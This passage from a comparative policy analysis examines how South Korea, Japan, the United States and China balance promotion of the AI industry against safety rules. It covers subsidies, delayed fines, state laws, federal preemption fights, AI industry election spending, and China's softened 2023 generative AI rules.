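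The plan is more specific about the kinds of support. The government will subsidise small businesses that adopt AI, give tax breaks for research and equipment, support data centres, and develop a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer. It also wants to create early demand by using AI itself. About 180,000 officials already have access to a government AI system called GENAI, and the plan calls for more use of models developed in Japan.

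The plan's safety measures mostly give tasks to officials:

- The AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, is to get more staff and examine highly capable models for threats to national security.
- Agencies are to get rules for introducing AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.
- Citizens who suffer harm are to get better advice services.
- Officials are to keep examining who should be liable when AI causes damage.
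- The government is to keep reviewing its rules, including the AI Promotion Act.

A company that ignored all of these measures would break no new law. Japan did, however, add penalties to a different statute, its privacy law. A 2026 amendment lets companies share personal data without consent if it serves only AI development or similar statistical work, but companies that do so must meet certain obligations or face penalties. Japan was therefore willing to threaten AI companies with penalties when it gave them something specific in return.

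### The case for Japan's approach and against it

The Cabinet Office's main argument is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Officials can revise guidelines as soon as they learn something new, and the government expects to rewrite the whole plan every year. Economists who favour learning before regulating rely on the same half of Collingridge's dilemma. Japan also has its own reasons to hurry. According to the plan, by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment, and the government hopes AI will ease labour shortages.

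Guidance can work without fines when a company expects to need the ministry's goodwill later, for instance to win a contract or a subsidy. That is true of many Japanese companies, but less so of a foreign developer with no public contracts in Japan. Critics also point out that companies that follow the guidelines bear costs that careless competitors avoid.

The AI Promotion Act had an early test in January 2026, when Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to stop the misuse of Grok that also led to the EU's new ban on sexual images. X restricted Grok's image feature at about the same time. But British and European authorities, which could threaten large fines, were also pressing the company, so the episode doesn't show that Japanese guidance would have worked alone.

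Japan's Cabinet Office seems less confident than it was. It writes that AI agents have made the risks considerably more complex and serious, and promises to review the AI Promotion Act "proactively and continuously". The review could lead to fines, but the plan doesn't specify what evidence would justify them.

### Three differences that matter

| | South Korea | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotion in the law took effect | 22 January 2026, extended on 21 July 2026 | June to September 2025 |
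| Duties with a penalty took effect | 22 January 2026 | None in this law |
| Fines for ordinary breaches | From January 2027, unless the ministry extends the suspension | None |
| Who promotes and who supervises | The science ministry does both | The Cabinet Office coordinates both |
| What it takes to start fining | The ministry ends the suspension | Parliament passes a new law |

Korea's act brought in support and duties together, if duties are counted from the day they bind. This is roughly what a government should do if it fears that industry would block safety rules introduced later. But public money for chips and models came earlier and the fines will come later, so although both halves of the law have applied to Korean companies for a year, only the support has had full force.

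The suspended duties still have some effect. Companies had sent 461 online questions to the ministry's help desk by late September, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Companies that ask how to label their images probably intend to follow the rule. Japanese companies also receive guidelines, but they don't have to prepare for a date when fines may begin.

Korea's science ministry designs support for the AI industry, writes the detailed rules, decides disputed cases of high-impact AI and would impose the fines. Part of the ministry's job is to help the industry grow, and a strict investigation might make success at that harder to show. Japan spreads the work more widely, but its Cabinet Office coordinates both the promotion of AI and its safety. The regulator of American savings and loans had a similar double role in the 1980s.

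In August 2025, weeks after South Korea's science ministry chose SK Telecom as one of its five national AI builders, the privacy regulator, which is separate from the ministry, fined the company about 135 billion won over a leak of customers' data. The fine was about 4,500 times the maximum in the AI Basic Act. SK Telecom's role in the national AI programme did not protect it from the fine, which it challenged in court. For this reason, Min expects meaningful oversight of AI in Korea to come from privacy law.

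The biggest difference is that fines become possible in Korea in January 2027 if the ministry does nothing more, whereas Japan will have none unless its parliament acts. Fines are therefore the default in Korea, as the high-risk duties were in Europe, but the Korean ministry can delay them without a vote. Even if the suspension ended, the 30 million won maximum would be a weak penalty, and only a vote in the National Assembly could raise it.

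### Unclear guidance or lobbying?

The law has caused confusion in Korea. Of the 461 questions to the help desk, 212 were about the transparency duties, although the ministry had already published detailed guidelines. Choi Kyoungjin, a professor at Gachon University, called the definition of high-impact AI the worst example of vagueness and told Financial News (2026) that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation. A government that fined companies under criteria it hadn't finished writing would probably, and rightly, lose some of the cases.

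But unclear guidance doesn't explain the original suspension very well. The ministry announced it in September 2025, before it had consulted the public on its full set of draft rules and months before any company had tried to follow them. The suspension also covered the duty to appoint a Korean representative, which is easy to interpret without a guideline. Under the draft decree, a foreign company needs a representative if it had annual sales of at least 1 trillion won, AI service sales of at least 10 billion won or a daily average of at least a million Korean users.

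Lobbying fits the timing better. Companies asked for a moratorium, a governing-party legislator argued for the start-ups, and the ministry widened the suspension. Yet the ministry rejected a full moratorium and had held more than 70 rounds of consultation that included academics and civil society, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025). The ministry also described promotion as its own priority. Officials who already wanted to be lenient would have needed little persuading, much as the American officials who opposed derivatives rules in 1998 already agreed with the dealers.

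Most likely, the ministry's preference for promotion led to the suspension, industry pressure widened it, and unfinished guidance now gives companies a good reason to ask for an extension. These causes reinforce one another. The ministry that would grant the extension hasn't finished the guidance, and each request to amend the act gives companies another reason to wait for its final version.

Little of this supports the narrow claim that public money creates the lobby. The KEF and the FKI are decades older than Korea's AI subsidies, and they lobby on issues from labour law to electricity prices. Showing that the subsidies mattered would require evidence that the five groups chosen to build national models, or other recipients, pressed for the suspension harder than similar companies without support.

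Other evidence could distinguish confusion from lobbying. Dated records of meetings between the ministry and business groups would show whether the October 2025 change followed a specific request. If the federations still want more time after the ministry publishes the missing notice and questions to its help desk largely stop, uncertainty was not their main concern. An extension limited to labelling and high-impact AI, with a fixed end date tied to the final notice, would fit the explanation the KEF has given. That explanation would not cover a decision to also keep excusing foreign companies that haven't appointed a representative.

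## United States: federal promotion, state rules and the fight over preemption

South Korea and Japan each put promotion and safety into one national AI law, but the United States has no general AI law. The federal government supports the industry, and a few states have written safety rules for it. Since 2025, the president and many Republicans in Congress have tried to override those rules through *preemption*, in which a national law or order stops states from applying their own rules. AI companies, their executives and their investors have funded both sides of the fight.

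### Federal support and a duty that lasted a year

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories and created a 25% tax credit for building and equipping them. Biden imposed the first duty on AI developers in October 2023 through an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. The order used a 1950 defence law to make companies tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold South Korea later chose, and share the results of their safety tests. Because wilfully refusing to comply is a crime, this was a safety rule, but it only required companies to hand over information.

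Reporting began in January 2024. The Commerce Department signed its largest grant contracts, with TSMC and Intel, that November. By payment date, most of the grants therefore came after the reporting duty, and only the tax credit came before it.

President Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports but never completed the rule. The president could end the American reporting duty alone, whereas European companies could get a delay only after two institutions passed a new law.

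Campaign money from AI companies does not explain the repeal well. The Republican platform promised the repeal in July 2024, while Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) dates the industry's heavy political spending to late 2024, when the industry turned its attention to the incoming administration. But the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had endorsed Trump that July, partly because of Biden's AI policy, so some of the industry was already pushing for the repeal.

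| Date | Further federal support |
| --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres |
| July 2025 | Congress raised the chip tax credit to 35% and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once |
| July 2025 | Trump replaced Biden's land order with one that also speeds up permits, and the Energy Department chose four sites |
| August 2025 | The government took about 10% of Intel in return for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company |

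The deduction may be worth more to AI companies than the grants. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $210 million, instead of spreading the saving over several years. Many states add their own tax breaks. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, gave up about $928 million in sales tax in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislature's audit commission.

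Biden and Trump both promoted the industry, but Biden imposed a duty that Trump removed. Promotion alone therefore did not determine whether the federal government favored rules.

### Rules from the states

California, the industry's home state, was the first state to regulate the most powerful AI models. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had endorsed. New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

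| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main target | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Much the same developers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
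| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The industry won concessions in both states before companies had any duties under the new laws. SB 53 dropped the audits, and Hochul negotiated New York's maximum fines down from the $10 million and $30 million that legislators had approved. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. Both states passed a law despite the opposition, and both also support the industry. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster if the legislature funds one, and New York had committed money to a shared AI computing centre before it passed the RAISE Act.

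### The attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of its tax and spending bill. The Senate version tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That vote exaggerates the opposition. Earlier votes and negotiations suggest that many Republicans would have accepted some version of the ban. Once Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the five-year compromise she had negotiated, the ban was bound to fail, and even its main champion, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. It failed largely because it threatened another well-organised group, state officials. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had objected to losing their powers. A second attempt that year also failed because of opposition in both parties, NOTUS reported.

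Trump then tried to bypass Congress with an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, asked the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones and threatened to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can displace one. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal move since then on similar grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after the order.

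The next proposal offered federal duties in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would stop states from regulating the development of AI models, but not their use. A state could still forbid employers to use biased hiring software, for example, but California could no longer require developers to publish summaries of their training data.

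The federal duties would have been stricter than California's in some respects. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, and could have owed up to $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits every six months. State attorneys general would have helped enforce the federal standards.

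Three of the draft's six sponsors were Democrats, yet other House Democrats rejected it within hours. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that a minimum standard for states would become a maximum. His objection matters most for harms that nobody has noticed yet, because legislators in 50 states are more likely to respond quickly than a Congress that has struggled to pass legislation.

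The freeze also raises the question of sequence. If the federal duties applied from the day it began, companies would have rules throughout. If the audits instead waited for an agency to write standards, the industry would grow without either the state or the federal rules, much as American savings and loans grew before strict supervision. In the illustration of the race between regulators and industry, where the industry's strength doubles every year, a three-year wait would leave it eight times as strong.

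Obernolte and Trahan returned on 23 July with the FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps independent audits and incident reports and covers only companies that spend heavily on AI research. It is also meant to set uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws,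 but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

### The White House Accord

While Congress debated legal duties, companies made promises to the administration in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord is broader than its title suggests, because the administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI.

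Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors should check.

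The accord contains no safety rules, because a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. A company that publicly promises an audit and then misleads customers about it might still face a deception case under ordinary consumer law. Auditing firms that gain clients through the accord would also have a reason to support a law making audits compulsory, in line with Dewatripont and Roland's argument about building constituencies. But the accord could also weaken support for such a law, since companies can cite it as proof that no law is necessary.

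### A campaign model from crypto

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 study. The experts most often named agenda-setting and open advocacy as channels of industry influence, followed by influence over academic research (ten experts), control of information (nine), officials' deference to prestigious companies (seven) and influence over the media (seven). Most of these channels leave little trace in public records. Campaign money is easier to trace, but the industry had no large election fund of its own at the time of the interviews, and such money became a major channel only in 2025.

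The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 its main *super PAC*, Fairshake, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked critics. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Crypto groups spent $130 million that year, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, which gave the industry the federal framework it had wanted. Many members had already supported such a law, so it is unclear how much the spending helped, but AI investors had an obvious example to copy.

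Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, aiming to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). It wants light rules and a single national framework that overrides state laws. It shares a strategist with Fairshake and, like Fairshake, has separate committees for each party. The rival Public First network, which supports stronger safeguards, appeared months later.

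| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main disclosed donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $20 million to the network's non-profit parent; Anthropic staff, about $3.2 million to its super PACs |
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spent on races for Congress | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, by late October |
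| Largest single effort | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

These figures come from two pages of Citation Needed's spending tracker, *Leading the Future* and *Public First*, and leave out money that the networks don't have to disclose. Leading the Future said in April that its whole network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include gifts to its non-profit arm, Build American AI, and pledges that donors had not yet paid.

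Public First's super PACs spent about $10 million more than they had raised, and the difference probably came from their non-profit parent. Anthropic's gift to that non-profit is unlikely to be the direct source, because the company barred its use for elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). But a donation for other purposes can still free up money for campaigns.

Leading the Future had several times as much money as its rival but did not outspend it at first. By late June 2026, groups favouring light regulation had spent $22 million and groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026).

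### How the candidates did

The networks fought each other directly in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. By Sledge's figures, about 42% of their combined primary spending went into this race. Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, but the nomination did not go to an opponent of AI rules.

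Elsewhere, most candidates backed by the two networks won their primaries, but both networks often backed candidates who were likely to win anyway. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 won, one lost and two had yet to face voters. Everyone Public First backed except Bores won, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

The Fairshake network's advertised success rate of about 92% in 2026 was misleading because most of its wins came in safe races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers. The crypto industry also spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race, which he won.

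The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge's count in late October found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future made its biggest general-election effort, about $5 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Stan also reports that most Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

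The defeats don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the Republican losses to the Iran war and rising costs. Half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans, so the group would have lost many races in any year when Democrats did well. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger about data centres helped to decide key races. The ballot measures are better evidence for this than the congressional results, because people voting on them were deciding only about data centres.

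Such money also has influence beyond winning seats. White notes that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from legislators' fear of becoming a target. Election results would not show a member of Congress dropping a bill to avoid the treatment Bores received. That fear has probably weakened since November, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

### Did public support create this lobby?

Private investors paid for most of the industry's growth. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2025, about ten times the chip grant budget, which the government spread over several years. OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center, and their investors would have had a lot to protect even without federal grants.

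Most of the donors were also not grant recipients. The largest chip grants went to manufacturers such as Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron. Leading the Future's money came mainly from two venture capitalists and from OpenAI's president and his wife. If subsidies had created the lobby, chip makers should be prominent among its funders.

The timing suggests that rules, rather than subsidies, triggered the creation of Leading the Future. The election fund started a month after Congress passed the 2025 tax breaks, but also a month after the Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws. Its main demand is a national framework that overrides state laws, which the AI industry had just failed to get. The crypto industry also fits the wide claim, because it built an even larger election fund without a federal subsidy programme.

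In a rough test of the narrow claim, similar federal contracts did not lead to the same politics at two AI companies. In mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. By the following spring, OpenAI's president was a leading donor to the network that wants light regulation, and Anthropic was the main known donor to the network that wants stronger rules.

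The narrow claim has some support, because the lobby has begun to ask for public money, which could make it more dependent on the government later. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to extend the chip tax credit to AI data centres. In the autumn of 2026 Leading the Future's network added a committee called Building the Future to back candidates who favour data centres. If Coate and Morris's argument is right, owners of data centres would fight hard to keep public support once they had it, so a lobby that grew without subsidies may end up defending them.

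Promotion has also created opponents. A data centre brings noise, construction and demand for electricity to a neighbourhood, while most of its profits go elsewhere. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The 2026 ballot measures show a reaction similar to the one the subsidised battery factory provoked in Michigan, but on a larger scale. This fits Olson's argument, because data centres place heavy burdens on particular towns, whose residents are much easier to organise than taxpayers in general.

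### A split that is narrower than it looks

Anthropic's support for rules weakens the idea that AI companies all lobby against regulation. Companies can have commercial reasons to want rules, as Laufer and colleagues' model shows. A developer that already publishes safety plans can comply cheaply with a law that requires them, and the law may cost its rivals more. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of pursuing its business interests in this way. The company's leaders may also believe what they say about the risks. Both motives lead to the same donations, so spending records aren't enough to tell them apart.

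Leading the Future wants national rules to replace state laws, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would also have replaced some of them. Carson, who called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake", also leads Public First's committee for Democratic candidates. The network that Anthropic funds and the bill that Anthropic wrote therefore differ somewhat on the states' role. Anthropic's side still differs from its rival in wanting binding duties for large developers, which matters because Congress has passed none.

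### Why there is still no federal law

Congress was slow to legislate long before Leading the Future existed, so the missing statute may not be mainly the lobby's doing. Senators proposed licensing advanced AI developers in 2023, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Congress has also failed for two decades to pass a general privacy law. These failures may reflect older technology lobbying as well as ordinary deadlock.

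Congress can act on AI when the harm is concrete and the large companies don't object. In April 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Only two House members voted against it, and several big technology companies supported it. The law's passage fits the view that industry opposition decides which rules pass, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that legislators agree more easily about fake nude pictures than about the risks of future AI models.

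Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate but no quick route to a law. Bills expire if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

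The new Democratic majorities can't easily impose rules alone. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that stricter legislation would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump, in turn, needs Democratic votes to pass a law that preempts state rules. Each side could therefore block the other, and a deal would probably look like the June draft, with federal duties for large developers in return for some limits on the states.

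Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue, though a federal standard is possible. Deadlock in Washington helps the industry by leaving companies without general federal duties, but it also leaves them subject to state laws. California's SB 53 will continue to apply unless a court, Congress or the state's legislature changes the law. If nothing changes, New York's duties will also begin to apply on 1 January 2027.

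## China: promotion first under a state that can overrule firms

In July 2023 the Chinese government softened many of the rules for generative AI that its internet regulator had proposed three months earlier. American AI companies and their investors spend heavily on elections, but Chinese companies have no competitive elections to spend on, and their government can halt a share sale or remove an app within days. The July 2023 change suggests that promotion can weaken safety rules in ways other than giving companies money for politics.

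### Support from 2017, rules from 2022

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. By 2019 the Beijing city government and the science ministry were sponsoring the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which later built what many regard as China's first large language model, according to the law professor Angela Zhang (2024) in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. State investment funds put billions of yuan into AI companies, and cities bought facial recognition systems from them. Binding rules on AI came later, each covering a particular use.

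| Date | Measure | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | National AI plan, followed by local subsidies | Promotion |
| March 2022 | Rules on algorithms that recommend content | Binding rules |
| January 2023 | Rules on synthetic media such as deepfakes | Binding rules |
| August 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Binding rules, with clauses that promote the industry |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through the economy | Promotion |
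| September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-generated content | Binding rules |
| January 2026 | AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Statement of policy, with no detailed duties |
| April 2026 (date issued) | Rules on AI companions and other human-like services | Binding rules |

Support was therefore reaching the industry about three years before the first of these AI rules applied. Cities competed to provide this support. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed local AI laws in 2022, mainly to promote the industry. Both require an assessment of high-risk AI before use, but neither includes a method for deciding which AI is high-risk. By early 2024 at least 17 city governments had promised start-ups vouchers to pay for computing power.

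The AI Plus plan aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The national five-year plan of March 2026 mostly repeats the AI Plus plan and, on safety, favours general institutions over measures against specific risks, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Much more money followed in 2026. Caixin reports linked from its article *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) cover a 60 billion yuan national AI fund (about $8 billion), which has begun to invest, and 800 billion yuan of state policy finance for the digital economy, AI and other priorities.

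The new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law directs the state to support innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. The clause gives regulators a legal basis for later rules, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. More legislation may follow. In July 2026 the internet regulator published a draft law on cyberbullying that covers AI-enabled abuse (AsiaOne, *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, 2026), and in August legislators reviewed a draft traffic law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026).

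### The general AI law

China once seemed likely to pass a general AI law soon. The State Council's May 2023 legislative plan listed preparing a draft among its priorities, according to Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023). China later moved away from a single AI law, Chambers and Partners reports. In March 2026 the national legislature promised only further research, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026).

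The government then changed its tone, promising in its 2026 legislative plan to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*). On 3 November an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a basic, comprehensive law. Three and a half years after the first announcement, the government has still not published an official draft.

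The Chinese legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defend this order in *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (China Daily, 2026). They argue that rules for particular uses fit the risks more precisely, and that courts and local pilots provide experience for a later national law. Gans's argument for learning from use supports the same approach. But Zhi and Dai also want legislators to focus now on removing barriers to AI development and filling gaps such as legal liability. A general law written with those priorities could promote the industry as much as restrain it.

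Like South Korea's science ministry, the NDRC would help write rules for an industry whose growth is part of its job. At a press conference in July 2026, its spokesman promised faster legislation and cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan in new investment in computing networks by 2030, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported.

### What changed between April and July 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The final rules, dated 10 July, took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts clause by clause in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The table combines their comparison with Zhang's and with Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

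| Subject | April draft | Final rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI that a company or university uses internally | Unclear whether the rules apply | Exempt |
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve its quality |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, remove it and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
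| Building profiles of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Checking users' real identity | Required | Not required |
| Users who break the rules | Suspend or end their service | May warn them or limit some functions instead |
| Fines set by these rules | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None, though the authorities can suspend the service |

Some of these changes fixed requirements that no company could have met. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. A scholar quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2023) thought the three-month deadline could be "a daunting challenge". The loss of the fines matters little, since the highest was about $14,000 and companies still face penalties under other laws. Companies could have obeyed the ban on profiling, however. Removing it gave developers more freedom with users' data and left users with only the general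 privacy law to protect them.

The final rules were stricter in a few places. They let the CAC have foreign services blocked, and they require companies to show inspectors their algorithms and details of their training data. Services that could influence public opinion still need a security assessment, and AI output must still uphold "core socialist values".

### Companies, ministries and cities

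Sun and Zeng think that several of the changes came from comments by industry and legal experts. They name six companies (Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk) and research institutes linked to the industry ministry. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, also attribute the substantial revisions to public feedback. Chinese companies had already won a similar change to the E-Commerce Law. Its first draft had eight detailed provisions on protecting customers' data, and according to Zhang, most of them disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology companies.

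Zhang attributes more of the 2023 changes to ministries. The CAC, whose predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department, wrote the draft alone, but six other agencies signed the final rules. Three of them, the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, are responsible for developing AI. Zhang reads the final text as a compromise after intense negotiation, in which officials who favoured development prevailed over those who wanted strict control.

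The text gained three articles that encourage AI applications, domestic chips and shared computing power, and it cites a law on scientific progress as one of its legal bases. These additions look like the work of ministries, since they assign tasks to the state. The looser duties on training data and profiling match what companies would want. Ministries and companies both had reason to support the exemption for internal use.

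Comments closed on 10 May, the CAC approved the rules internally on 23 May, and the seven agencies issued them seven weeks later. No public record shows which clauses changed during the consultation and which changed while the ministries negotiated. Outside commenters are also hard to separate from the ministries, because the industry ministry's institutes commented on rules that their own ministry later signed.

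Local governments had a strong interest in lenient rules. Beijing was home to 38 of China's 70 large language models in May 2023, and superiors judge local officials partly by economic growth. But neither Zhang nor Sun and Zeng report evidence that any city asked for a particular change. The weakness of the cities' own AI laws is better evidence of local influence.

### How lenient enforcement turns harsh

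Zhang argues that the wording of Chinese rules often matters less than what officials infer from them about the leadership's wishes. Officials' promotions depend on their superiors, so a regulator who expects the leadership to want growth will enforce even a strict text gently, and problems build up. When the leadership decides that these problems have become dangerous, every agency hurries to show its loyalty, and enforcement spreads far beyond the original problem. Zhang calls this the "dynamic pyramid model" in *High Wire*, according to Hendrix (2024) in *How China Regulates Tech*.

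The Chinese government supported internet platforms for years before regulating them strictly. During that time it rarely examined their mergers and punished them lightly. Then, on 2 November 2020, four financial regulators published draft rules that would require online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. The next day the authorities halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market flotation, which would have been the largest in history. About a week later the competition regulator published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms.

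The campaign soon reached online shopping, ride-hailing and private tutoring. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. The big technology companies had grown enormously with the government's support, but they could not stop the campaign, and between 2020 and 2022 they lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

The crackdown also frightened investors, and by June 2023 youth unemployment in China was above 20%. On 12 July the newsletter Pekingnology reported that China's second-highest leader had given a new signal of support for platform companies. The CAC published the milder AI rules a day later. Zhang believes the rules were partly meant to restore business confidence, so the damage from the crackdown probably made them weaker.

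Enforcement of the new rules began gently. Eleven companies had permission to offer their models to the public within about two weeks, and more than 40 models and applications had permission by January 2024. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register with a local CAC office. Zhang wrote in early 2024 that no AI company had yet been held liable under these laws, but that February a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service generated pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. In 2025 the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against misuse. This was stricter than enforcement in the first months, but much milder than the treatment of Alibaba.

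The platform case qualifies the idea of a race between regulators and industry. An industry in China may never become strong enough to block a rule, but it can become so important to the economy that enforcing the rule hurts the government. The leadership can still act, though it may wait until a problem is obvious. Zhang's main worry about AI is that some harms may be irreversible by then.

### The state as its own lobby

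The Chinese government makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. A city police force can hire a company to run its face recognition cameras, for example, and the company can then improve its software with the footage. A strict rule on face recognition would hurt the company, the state fund that invested in it and the police who rely on it. Zhang concludes that a government with so much at stake is not strongly committed to strict regulation.

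Central and local governments also organised the AI industry into alliances, setting up 83 by 2017 and more than 190 by the end of 2019. The best known has over 500 members, and its leaders include the CAC and the three ministries that promote AI. New associations are weaker evidence of a lobby in China than elsewhere, because the government uses them to guide companies as well as to hear their views.

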